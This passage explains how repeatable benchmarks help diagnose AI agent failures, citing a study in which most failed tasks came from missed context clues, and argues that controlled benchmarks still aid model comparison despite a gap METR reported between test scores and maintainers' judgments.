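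Because a benchmark is repeatable, researchers can also use it to find out why an agent fails. Chen and colleagues examined the failures on those 200 tasks and found that more than 70% involved a missed clue from earlier in the task, such as which folder the agent was in. They then reran the failed tasks with the missing information added to the prompt, for example "You are in the /root directory." GPT-4o solved 60.9% of them and Llama solved 52.4%. The hints came from people who knew where each attempt had gone wrong, so an automatic reminder would probably help less. But the experiment shows that many of the failures came from losing track of the situation rather than from an inability to use the tools.

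It would be hard to test a deployed agent repeatedly under identical conditions, because customers' requests and circumstances vary. If a company's agent completes 70% of requests one month and 75% the next, the model may have improved, but the requests may also have been easier or a broken service may have come back. When two models attempt the same tasks with the same tools and evaluator, there are fewer other explanations for a difference in their scores. Although METR found a gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, it doesn't argue against using benchmarks to compare models, and it advises forecasters to treat them as one piece of evidence.
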